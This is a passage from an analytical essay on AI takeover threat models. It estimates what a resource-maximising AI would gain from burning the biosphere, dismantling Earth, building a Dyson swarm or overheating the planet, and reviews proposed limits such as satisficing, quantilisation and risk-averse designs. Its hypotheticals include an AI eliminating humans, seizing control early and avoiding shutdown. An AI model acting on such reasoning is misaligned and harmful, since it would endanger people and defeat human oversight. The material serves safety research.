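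The Earth would be more useful to a system short of matter than to one short of energy. Its mass is about three millionths of the Sun's, a fraction thousands of times larger than the share of sunlight it receives. It also holds about half of the rock and metal in the four inner planets. If a system could mine those planets but could not yet reach the giant planets or other stars, the Earth would be a large share of the matter available to it.

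### Taking living things, or the planet, apart

Human bodies are worth very little as raw material. Together they weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, roughly a trillionth of the mass of Mercury, and burning them would release as much energy as the Sun gives off in ten nanoseconds.

The rest of the biosphere holds more energy. Living matter on land, nearly all of it plants, contains on the order of 10⁸ joules per square metre, about what the same ground receives from the Sun in a week to ten days. The total over 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land is roughly 1.5 × 10²² joules.

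| What the system takes | Energy | Time the Sun needs to emit as much | Technology needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 4 × 10¹⁸ joules | 10 nanoseconds | Burning |
| Living matter on land | 1.5 × 10²² joules | 40 microseconds | Burning, with machines to harvest it |
| Heavy hydrogen (deuterium) in the oceans | 1.6 × 10³¹ joules | 12 hours | Reactors that fuse deuterium completely |

The living matter on land holds about as much energy as the Sun emits in 40 microseconds, a negligible gain, though not zero, for a system that already had the Sun's whole output. The same energy would power human civilisation, which uses about 20 terawatts, for 24 years. It would therefore be worth most to a system that had only just taken control, when it had few other sources and a little more energy would let it build faster. Even at that stage, the Sun delivers the same amount to the land every week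 or so, and a system with enough solar panels would soon have no need to burn forests. Christiano called the gain from harvesting the biosphere a rounding error compared with the benefits of growing without regard for the climate.

The system could also dismantle the whole planet. Lifting all of the Earth's matter away against its own gravity takes about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which is nearly eight days of the Sun's entire output and about 15 times what the deuterium would supply. A system that relied on ordinary fusion would therefore lose energy by taking the planet apart for fuel. Dismantling it would make sense only if the system had a use for the material itself, or could turn matter into energy far more completely than fusion does. The system would also need a very large source of power before it started.

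### Blocking the sunlight

A Dyson swarm could supply that power. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) contains the most detailed plan for building one. It proposes taking Mercury apart and turning half of it into mirrors, which would orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and focus light on engines or solar cells.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up rock and launch it into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors send power back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the collected sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and each load takes five years to process and put into orbit. Under these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after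 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

A square metre of mirror needs about eight kilograms of material from Mercury. On these assumptions, digging up, processing and launching that material takes about 700 megajoules. The mirror then produces about 3 kilowatts, so it delivers that much energy in less than three days. This return is close to the "cheap lunch" that Benson-Tilsen and Soares had to assume. Collectors that would shade the Earth make up the energy used to build them as quickly as any others, so an indifferent maximiser that wanted more energy would build them too.

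The estimate depends on machines that can build more machines without human help. Armstrong and Sandberg don't claim that anyone is close to building them. They ask what known physics allows, and they assume that any task people can perform can also be automated. If such machines existed, the five-year processing time would have the most effect on how long the work took. If processing took six months instead, the same growth process would finish in roughly five or six years.

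Because the swarm grows exponentially, people would notice little change in sunlight for most of the construction period and would then lose nearly all of it within a few years. Whether the Earth freezes, as it usually does in accounts of this scenario, depends on where the swarm's waste heat goes. The energy the swarm uses ends up as heat, which it must radiate as infrared light. If it radiates this evenly in all directions, the Earth still receives about as much power as before. The Earth freezes if the swarm stores the energy, sends it elsewhere or points its radiators away from the Earth. Agriculture ends in either case, because plants can't photosynthesise with infrared light of such long wavelengths.

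If the system left a gap in the swarm for the Earth, the amount of sunlight it lost would depend on the size of the gap. The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is a minimum, because it counts only the light that hits the planet. The Sun is over 100 times as wide as the Earth, and light from its whole disc has to get through. A swarm at Mercury's distance would need a round gap about 430,000 kilometres in radius, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm. Most of the light passing through would miss the Earth, although a second layer of collectors farther out could catch some of it.

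The gap also has to follow the Earth around its orbit. A band wide enough to keep the Earth in full sunlight all year would cover about 0.7 per cent of the sphere. (If the Sun were a point, the band would cover only 0.004 per cent.) Collectors in ordinary orbits couldn't avoid this band, since every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. They could turn edge-on whenever they came between the Earth and the Sun, which would leave about one in 70,000 idle at any moment.

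The swarm would lose less energy if it closed the gap and lit the Earth artificially. If it converted a third of its sunlight into power and its lamps wasted nothing, replacing all of the Earth's daylight would take about a billionth of the Sun's output (1.4 × 10⁻⁹). The system would have to design the swarm for that purpose, though. A swarm that left the whole band empty would give up several million times as much energy.

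### Heating the Earth

Christiano thought industrial growth on Earth was the more likely danger, and it requires no work in space. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, regardless of what they make or how little carbon dioxide they emit.

This heat is negligible today. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 for the greenhouse effect of human emissions. It would grow in step with energy use, however, and the resulting warming is easy to estimate. The Earth settles at the temperature at which it radiates as much heat as it receives, and what it radiates rises with the fourth power of temperature. If waste heat adds a fraction x to the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the average surface temperature rises from T₀ to

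T = T₀(1 + x)^¼,

where T₀ is 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of its sunlight and absorbs the rest, about 120,000 terawatts.

If today's power use of 20 terawatts doubled nine times, it would reach about 10,000 terawatts. The heat released would equal between 8 and 9 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and would warm the surface by about 6 °C. A full 10 per cent would warm it by about 7 °C. After 13 doublings, industry would release more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. When the two are equal, the warming would be 54 °C.

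Balbi and Lingam take three levels of warming from earlier research as possible limits for life. The last two columns show the formula's results for each level.

| Warming | Expected effect | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide, if the change is fast | 9% | 9 |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 18% | 10 |
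| 42 °C | The upper atmosphere becomes moist and the planet loses its water | 72% | 12 |

Only three doublings of energy use separate an ecological disaster from a planet without oceans. Energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the industrial revolution, and at that rate nine doublings take a little over 300 years. At 1 per cent, 12 doublings take about 840 years, which fits Balbi and Lingam's conclusion that the planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. An automated industry that doubled its energy use every year would reach that point in 12 years.

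The formula is crude, and Balbi and Lingam checked it against a detailed climate simulation. For heavily industrialised regions in 2100, the formula gives 0.36 °C of warming from waste heat, while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. They think their figures are too low because the formula leaves out further changes in the climate, such as changes in the composition of the atmosphere. The oceans would delay the warming. At 10,000 terawatts, heating just the top 100 metres by 6 °C would take nearly three years, so if industry doubled every month, the warming would lag far behind its growth.

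The amount of warming also depends on the source of the power. Solar panels on the ground mostly take light that would have warmed the ground anyway. Even perfectly black panels add heat equal to only 30 per cent of the power they collect, the share that the Earth used to reflect. If they covered the entire planet, the formula gives a warming of about 27 °C, but plants would already have no light. With nuclear power, or energy sent down from collectors in space, all of the energy becomes added heat. The quick version of this route therefore needs fusion or something like it, as well as factories that can build more factories.

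Heat also causes problems for machines, so a system with access to space would eventually move its industry there, where it could add as much radiating surface as it needed. Overheating the Earth first would save it time.

### What it would cost to wait

A system that wanted to keep the Earth habitable would have to build more slowly. Christiano guessed that this would delay it by "more like a month than a year", and put an AI's total gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. He estimated that the system would give up well under a billionth of the resources it would ultimately reach. Neither showed a calculation, but both the length of the delay and the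 share of resources lost can be checked.

An optimiser that delayed expanding into space would lose access to some matter and energy, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. Each year some distant galaxies pass beyond the reach of anything that sets out from here, even at the speed of light. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that a light signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts this boundary at a redshift of about 1.8. Redshift measures how much expansion has stretched the light, and in standard cosmology a redshift of 1.8 corresponds to about 16 billion light years.

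A signal sent a year later falls about one light year short of the old boundary. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share lost in a year is about

3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Ord rounds this yearly loss to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies out of 20 billion. At that rate, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, and the loss reaches a billionth only after five years. Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth corresponds to delays from five years down to two days.

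Stars also keep burning while the system waits. The Sun has about five billion years left at roughly its present output, so a year's delay wastes about one part in five billion of that energy. This roughly doubles the loss from a one-year delay, but the total is still below a billionth. The figure also doesn't depend on the system leaving the Solar System, since one that stayed would lose a similar share of its sunlight.

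Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies, but these proportions would change little. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes could reach about four billion galaxies if launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light, but only 116 million at 50 per cent. Ord finds that a given delay loses about the same fraction of the reachable galaxies at any speed above 2 per cent of the speed of light.

The figures for other galaxies depend on such probes being possible. They would have to survive for millions or billions of years, slow down on arrival and build an industry from whatever they found. In Armstrong and Sandberg's optimistic design, the part that does the building weighs 30 grams, and six hours of the Sun's output would launch enough probes for every galaxy in reach. If that part weighed 500 tonnes, the launch could take as long as 11,400 years, and a month's delay would hardly matter.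 Ord also assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating as current theory predicts. If it doesn't, this part of the loss could shrink or vanish.

The length of the delay is harder to estimate, because it depends on how fast an automated industry could double. Suppose that the system caps its waste heat on the Earth at 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight. This allows 60 times today's energy use with a warming of less than 1 °C. Further growth then has to happen in space. If the industry there starts out a thousandth as large as the one the system could have used without the cap, it needs ten doublings to catch up. The delay is a month if industry doubles every three days, and five years if it doubles every six months.

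Greenblatt's guess of less than a month therefore requires extraordinarily fast growth. His conclusion that the loss would be small is much safer. With doublings every six months, the loss is still only about a billionth, or two billionths if wasted starlight counts. Even a 31-year delay, as long as Armstrong and Sandberg's whole construction period, would lose about six billionths of the reachable galaxies.

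Keeping humans alive could take even fewer resources. Greenblatt compares three ways of doing it. Preserving the Earth's environment would take the most, though he thinks it would probably still be less than a billionth of the system's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruined the planet would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth, although many people would regard that as death.

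These estimates leave out any danger that humans might pose to the optimiser. Ord remarks that a civilisation should accept a year's delay if it raised the chance of success by even one part in five billion. The same arithmetic gives a hostile or indifferent machine a reason to eliminate people, because a survivor with a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining its plans would reduce its expected gains as much as a five-year delay. Christiano answered that a powerful system could guard against humans with less than a trillionth of its resources and bring the chance of serious trouble well below one in a billion. If he is right, keeping people alive would still take little from the optimiser, though the amount may depend more on how dangerous they are than on how much sunlight they use.

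Treating the loss from delay as small also assumes that the system is patient. If its goal counted a paperclip made next year as worth 1 per cent less than one made today, waiting a month would lose about 0.08 per cent of what it could otherwise achieve, 50 million times the loss from the expansion of the universe. A month's delay could also lose it a lot in a race with rival AIs, where the system that grew fastest might take the others' share.

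## Would a strong optimiser stop before using everything?

A maximiser would take the Earth's resources even if they advanced its goal only slightly, so people would be safer if the system stopped before using everything. It might stop because more resources wouldn't advance its goal, or because it didn't pursue the goal to the limit. Premise 3, that more resources always serve the goal better, rules out the first possibility, and the assumption that the system is a maximiser rules out the second.

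### Does the system have to be a maximiser?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) objects that the argument depends on the system being a maximiser, only one kind of goal-directed system. She accepts that maximisers tend to seek control of everything. An agent that wants everything to be red and one that wants everything to be a cube would both be satisfied by red cubes, but they would still fight if energy ran short.

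A system can push towards an outcome in many circumstances without taking every chance to bring it about. Grace calls these systems "pseudo-agents". Every physical system is one to some degree, because exact maximisation takes more computation than any machine can do. A thermostat takes very few of the chances to keep a room at 68 degrees, while a machine that keeps it there by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire takes far more. Grace also imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", which together keep a house tidy. It doesn't search for new ways to keep the house tidy, so it would never find the plan of removing the residents.

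This shows that goal-directed behaviour need not be extreme. However, developers also want AI to solve problems that nobody has solved, and a machine made of reflexes cannot do that. The harder case is a system that searches widely for new plans and still stops before using everything.

Some theorists argue that capable systems will turn themselves into maximisers, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out through its own choices. Grace agrees that this creates some pressure but says nobody knows how strong it is. An agent's attempt to correct its preferences can also fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and lowers their value to that of pears, its preferences are as inconsistent as before. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024)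 argues that a rational agent need not follow expected utility theory at all.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*…, also disputes the theoretical argument, but describes a good reply available to Yudkowsky. He could drop the theorems and argue that agents with preferences about the whole world are easier to train and more competitive, which would make the dispute about engineering and markets.

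### Limits on the goal

Even a maximiser might have a goal with limits. Grace notes that some goals are easy to satisfy and others concern only the near future.

Bostrom considered an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips, in a passage that *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* quotes. Once it has made them, more paperclips are no use to it. But its sensors or memories could be wrong, so it can never be certain of the count. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, its expected score is the probability that it has succeeded, and anything that raises this probability is an improvement. Suppose the AI starts with a doubt of one in 1,000 and each further unit of resources halves it. After k units, its expected score is

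1 − 2⁻ᵏ/1,000,

which rises with every unit and never reaches 1. The goal has a limit, but the demand for resources doesn't. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes the same result for ten paperclips. Bostrom's name for it is "infrastructure profusion".

A target that the system must keep meeting is more dangerous. Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022) considers the goal of producing 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice current output. A system could hit that figure without taking over, but as optimisation increases, more of it goes into making the result reliable and hard to undo, and people are among the things that could undo it.

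The gains from extra certainty soon become tiny. In the example above, an AI that lost a trillionth of a point for each unit of resources it used would stop after 29 units. Bostrom's outcome therefore requires a goal with no penalty for using effort or resources, or with a penalty the AI can avoid, perhaps by setting up machines whose consumption doesn't count as its own.

A goal can also be limited to a period of time. If only this year's paperclips count, the system gains nothing from a Dyson swarm that takes 31 years to build. It might still seize control early in the year so that nobody could switch it off later, and it would have no reason to preserve anything beyond the end of the year. Limiting the goal to a place protects people much less, because an AI whose goal covers only one factory, but covers it for ever, can use energy from anywhere to defend it.

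Discounting the future has a similar effect to a deadline, but whether it prevents expansion depends on how fast the system can grow. If its industry grows by a factor g each year, and its goal multiplies the value of a result by d for each year of delay, investing in growth is worthwhile whenever gd is greater than 1. If industry doubles every year, halving the value of results each year exactly cancels the growth. The swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would grow faster, from today's 20 terawatts to a third of the Sun's output in 31 years. That is an increase of about six trillion times, or a factor of 2.6 a year on average. Building the swarm would be worthwhile unless the goal discounted the future by more than about 61 per cent a year.

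Another option is to subtract a penalty for side effects, so that the system maximises U − λI, where I measures how much it changes outside its task and λ sets how much each change counts. In the four-bit example of the Bit Universe, burning the human region raises the agent's score from 2 to 4, or half a point per bit. If the agent loses more than half a point for each human bit it changes, it leaves the region as 1010, which no positive weight on the region achieved.

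The real world has no labelled human region, so designers would have to decide what I includes. Leaving out something people need would give them another proxy goal, while counting every change would penalise curing a disease as well as poisoning a river. The system could also gain by preventing people from changing things, unless I counts only its own effects. The penalty may not deter the system if λ is small, and may stop it from doing anything if λ is very large.

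### Satisficing

Designers could limit how hard the system pursues its goal instead of limiting the goal itself. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean aiming for a good enough result. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of someone who stops looking for an apartment once they find one that will do. A satisficer that needed only a 99 per cent chance of having met its goal could make Bostrom's million paperclips, become 99.9 per cent sure of the count and stop.

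The threshold removes the need to continue, but it doesn't rule out extreme plans. Turning the Earth into paperclip-counting equipment also scores above 0.99. A satisficer's choice among acceptable plans depends on the order in which it considers them. The apartment hunter mostly sees ordinary apartments and so picks one. If no ordinary option meets the threshold, the search moves on to stranger ones. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* studies a small learning model in which exploration doesn't settle when the satisfaction level is too high. Satisficing is therefore safest for easy tasks, where a maximiser would often be unnecessary.

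*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a stronger form, in which a system must meet several thresholds at once and can't make up for a shortfall in one by exceeding another. Its example is a world where everyone has enough and humanity stays within the planet's environmental limits. A system with that task has no reason to pursue one number to the extreme. But much of the protection for humans depends on including the threshold that everyone has enough, which human extinction would fail.

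### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, designed a more exact version of satisficing, called a quantiliser, for a 2016 workshop paper. In MIRI's explanation, a quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, γ, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random, with probability proportional to its weight in γ. When q = 1, it imitates γ. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that have nonzero probability under γ.

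Let c(a) be the harm from action a, which is never negative, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser takes that action. Because Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from γ. If people acting normally would cause a catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁹, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would cause one with probability at most 10⁻⁷. The probability is that high only if every catastrophic action is in the top 1 per cent.

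The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A maximiser lacks this protection, because the single action it picks might be a harmful one. *When to use quantilization* points out that this also applies to an agent that maximises its score minus a penalty for unusual actions, since it too tends to settle on one action. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on how much it favours any action achieves a higher expected score.

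The guarantee costs performance. Suppose the scores of human plans follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10:

| Fraction q | Average score | Upper limit on probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 118 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 127 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.000001 | 149 | 10⁻³ |

The same limit applies to successes. If one human plan in a billion would cure ageing, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten million chance of picking such a plan. By Yudkowsky's measure, picking from the top 1 per cent is only about 6.6 bits of optimisation. So a quantiliser is safer largely because it optimises less strongly than premise 1 assumes. It suits tasks where people's ordinary plans often work and a somewhat better one would be enough.

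The guarantee also depends on how safe the actions in γ are. If one in a hundred is catastrophic, setting q at 0.01 guarantees nothing. To choose q, a designer needs to estimate the expected error and decide what level of risk is acceptable, and *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would do either. *When to use quantilization* points out that the guarantee also assumes the score leaves out only harms. If human actions also have huge unmeasured benefits that offset huge harms, a quantiliser could keep the harms and lose the benefits, so only imitation is safe. According to the post, a fully general, autonomous task should be modelled as having both huge benefits and huge harms, because actions can have consequences far into the future.

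Repetition weakens the guarantee further. If each choice carries a 10⁻⁷ chance of catastrophe, ten million choices could cause one catastrophe on average. A sequence of choices can also add up to a plan that γ would almost never produce. If each of five steps becomes up to 100 times as likely as under γ, the whole sequence becomes up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Applying the method once to complete plans avoids this multiplication. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does this for a standard model of step-by-step decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

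A quantiliser may still seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisation among the decision rules it analyses, so its analysis is not limited to maximisers. The 1/q limit still holds, but it helps only if the people or systems γ is based on rarely seize power themselves.

### Two proposals from 2026

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose making an agent so satisfied with its usual rewards that it avoids anything new. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a very large loss, −L, is possible. Suppose L is 999 and the agent gets about 0.9 per step. A new scheme that might bring 1 is worth trying only if the agent thinks the chance of the large loss is below one in 10,000. If its expected value falls to −1 or lower, a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also take control at random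 moments, less and less often, so the agent can learn from them.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that in the long run the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that its own optimising never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. An event is simple, roughly, if a short computer program could recognise it. It is unclear whether human extinction, or the early stages of a plan that leads to it, would be simple enough. The agent is a variant of AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly. Like quantilisation, the proposal relies on a trusted source of behaviour for its safety.

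Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, relies on diminishing returns instead. Its main example is an AI that values w dollars' worth of resources at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

By this formula, $100 is worth 0.63, $1,000 is worth 0.99995 and the whole universe is worth at most 1. More is always better, so premise 3 is still literally true, but beyond the first thousand dollars, further gains hardly ever justify a risk. The AI prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of everything. People could therefore keep it from rebelling by paying it a small wage, provided it thought it was more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully.

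Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that risk aversion would not restrain an AI almost certain to win, so it works only while premise 5 is false. They recommend it mainly for earlier, weaker systems. They suggest training on gambles for less than $1,000 and testing on gambles for up to $100,000. They report that in early experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomical stakes. In a forum discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, one of them was unsure whether anyone could train superintelligent systems to be reliably risk-averse. In comments on a Forethought newsletter, one of the proposal's authors said that how to train a quantiliser is also an open problem.

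### Would the limits last?

Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligent satisficer, which only aims to reach some threshold, would remain one. It might build a maximiser or rewrite itself as one, because a maximiser would easily meet the threshold. Similarly, a very lazy person who could create hard-working genies might find that creating them was the laziest option.

This is a serious problem for a simple satisficer. Its threshold makes it indifferent between creating a maximiser and any other acceptable plan, and on a hard task creating a maximiser might be the first adequate plan it finds. The objection is much weaker against a maximiser with a limited goal. An agent that cares only about this year's paperclips has the usual instrumental reason to preserve that goal, because a successor that cared about every future year might sacrifice this year's production. Thornley and MacAskill argue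 that their risk-averse agents would also be stable. Such agents satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and if they reject each of a set of independent gambles, they also reject the whole set.

Designers therefore face a trade-off. A maximiser with a limited goal has reason to keep the limit, but it may keep using resources to become more certain that it has met the goal. A satisficer can stop much earlier, though it has no inherent reason to remain a satisficer. Quantilisation partly avoids the trade-off, because an action chosen by a quantiliser is at most 1/q times as likely to hand its decisions to a maximiser as an action drawn from γ. MIRI's summary assumes that such delegation is very unlikely under γ, but it might be common if γ were based on people who routinely build powerful AI systems.

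Yudkowsky also argues that one unlimited part of a goal is enough to make an AI want all the Sun's light. He expects training to produce messy goals with perhaps a hundred parts. Limits on space, time and effort require extra machinery, so he thinks at least one part will probably lack them. Suppose an AI adds up the scores of its parts, and 99 of them can gain nothing more. The AI will then use every further unit of energy to raise the score of the hundredth, which has no limit.

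The conclusion that a strong optimiser would use everything follows if the AI maximises the sum of its goal's parts. It doesn't follow for Grace's pseudo-agents, or for a system that must meet several thresholds and gets no credit for exceeding them. Yudkowsky's claim that unlimited goals are simpler is plausible, but he doesn't measure how strongly training favours simplicity. A system trained only on short tasks gets no reward for results years later, though it could still acquire a goal that extends that far.

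Yudkowsky also argues that developers would not settle for an AI that wanted little. If OpenAI built one that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or another company would continue. These companies want to cure cancer and ageing, and Yudkowsky doubts that an AI could do this without being tenacious. He compares such an AI to the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn as a result of its general search for winning positions. He adds that a version that let its opponent have a pawn or two would not be simpler to build.

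Competition makes it very unlikely that every developer will settle for systems that do little, but a system can do a great deal and still stop when its task is finished. Grace argues that customers have reasons to want this. If maximisers do harm whenever someone specifies their goals slightly wrongly, they will also cause smaller problems for their users. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. Grace therefore expects the market to favour an intermediate degree of goal-directedness, though probably still more than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Buyers can also correct only for problems they notice in time, so they have no reason to avoid a system that behaves well until it can take control.

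## What would a randomly chosen goal imply for humans?

People who make the argument often call the optimiser's goal random, but a random draw requires a distribution, meaning a list of possible goals and a probability for each. Some theorists draw goals evenly over outcomes, and others give more weight to simple goals. For systems that people will build, the relevant distribution is the one that training produces. The prospects for humans differ greatly between these three distributions.

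### Goals drawn evenly over outcomes

Suppose every possible outcome gets a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest value. If one outcome in a million contains living humans, a system that could bring about any outcome, and chose the one with the highest value, would have a one-in-a-million chance of choosing an outcome with living humans.

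This near-certainty of extinction depends on the system's power. If the system could choose only between one outcome with people and one without, it would be equally likely to prefer either.

The one-in-a-million figure also depends on how we divide the future into outcomes. If we list every arrangement of atoms separately, hardly any contain a living person, but if we list only "humans survive" and "humans die out", half of all goals favour survival. An even distribution is therefore less neutral than it sounds, because somebody has to justify the choice of list.

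### Options and power

Most mathematical work on random goals is about whether an agent would seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The rewards represent the agent's goal, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximises reward.

In a simple example, an agent that cares only about the long run must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to one end state, A, and the right branch lets the agent choose between B, C and D. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state has a one in four chance of being the best. The agent goes left only if A is the best, so it goes right for three quarters of goals. With 99 end states on the right, it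 would go right for 99 per cent of goals.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and E is the average over possible goals. Power is roughly the best future reward per step, averaged over the goals the agent might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's power in state A is ½, the average of one draw. When it can choose between B, C and D, its power is ¾, the average of the best of three draws.

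The theorems don't assume independent rewards. They take any goal and compare the versions made by swapping its rewards between states. If a goal gives 10 to one of the four states and 0 to the others, it has four versions, and the agent goes right in every version except the one that gives the 10 to A. If a goal gives 0 to one state and 10 to the others, the agent goes right when A gets the 0 and is indifferent in the other three versions. The theorems guarantee only that at least as many versions favour the branch with more options as favour the other.

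Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other futures open.

None of this is about harming humans. B, C and D might all contain people, in which case three quarters of goals would lead to a world with people. Killing everyone may even reduce the agent's options. Turner and colleagues expect an agent in a room with a vase not to break it straight away, because that would leave it fewer options, and humans are like the vase in this respect. But this is only a reason for the agent to wait. It eventually settles on an end state, and if only one of the four contains people, three quarters of goals lead to a world without them.

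Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand whether power-seeking agents tend to disempower anyone. Thorstad objects that the argument depends on this missing part. He thinks the theorems support at most the claim that an agent already pursuing a catastrophic goal would resist being switched off.

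He also questions whether counting states predicts behaviour well. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. In the small case above, splitting A into four almost identical states would reduce the share of goals that favour the right branch from three quarters to three sevenths. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting about equally, then counting states is also a poor way to predict how agents would respond to shutdown.

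### When random goals predict behaviour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence thesis by imagining a superintelligence with random desires. In a draft of the paper, he makes three assumptions about these desires. Our best estimate of how much the agent likes a world is the same for every possible world, its actual liking is as likely to be above that estimate as below it, and learning how much it likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others. It follows that, for any two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. If it can only seize a power station or count sheep, the probability of each is one half.

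With three or more acts to choose from, an agent with a randomly chosen goal is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages vary less than single values. An act that leads to one world for certain has twice the spread of an act that could lead to any of four with equal probability. An act with a wider spread is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow also finds that the agent is biased towards keeping its present desires and towards acts that leave it more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the case for keeping desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

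Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or more resources. An agent that stays alive might even leave more to chance, because a new and disruptive agent makes the future harder to predict. He concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe weakly at best.

His results are not very reassuring, though. He proves that an agent with three possible acts has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each one, and that with four acts the minimum is 12.5 per cent. A 25 per cent chance is intolerable if one of the three acts would kill everyone.

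The even odds also apply only to single plans. Suppose an agent has ten complete plans, and nine of them begin with gathering resources. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of gathering resources, even though it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes works this way. In his example, an agent can take a prize on any day or wait for another, and almost all of its plans involve waiting on the first day. Whether gathering resources opens up more plans than it closes depends on the agent's situation. In reply to a critic, Gallow added that plans with more steps are also less predictable, so two of the biases he describes can conflict. He had no idea which would be stronger.

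Tarsney compares positions by what an agent could bring about from them, without counting plans. If one position allows everything that another allows and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. Survival roughly meets this condition, because a living agent can do nothing and get the same results as a dead one. If a position extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Gaining money, energy or computing power may come close to extending them in this way.

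Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank all such choices and predict what agents with random goals prefer. His proof applies whenever there are more than two outcomes. For example, with four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, leaving the others at ⅙ each.

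| What the agent values | Score if it can rule out one outcome | Score if it can raise one outcome to ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | ⅚ |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | ⅓ | ½ |
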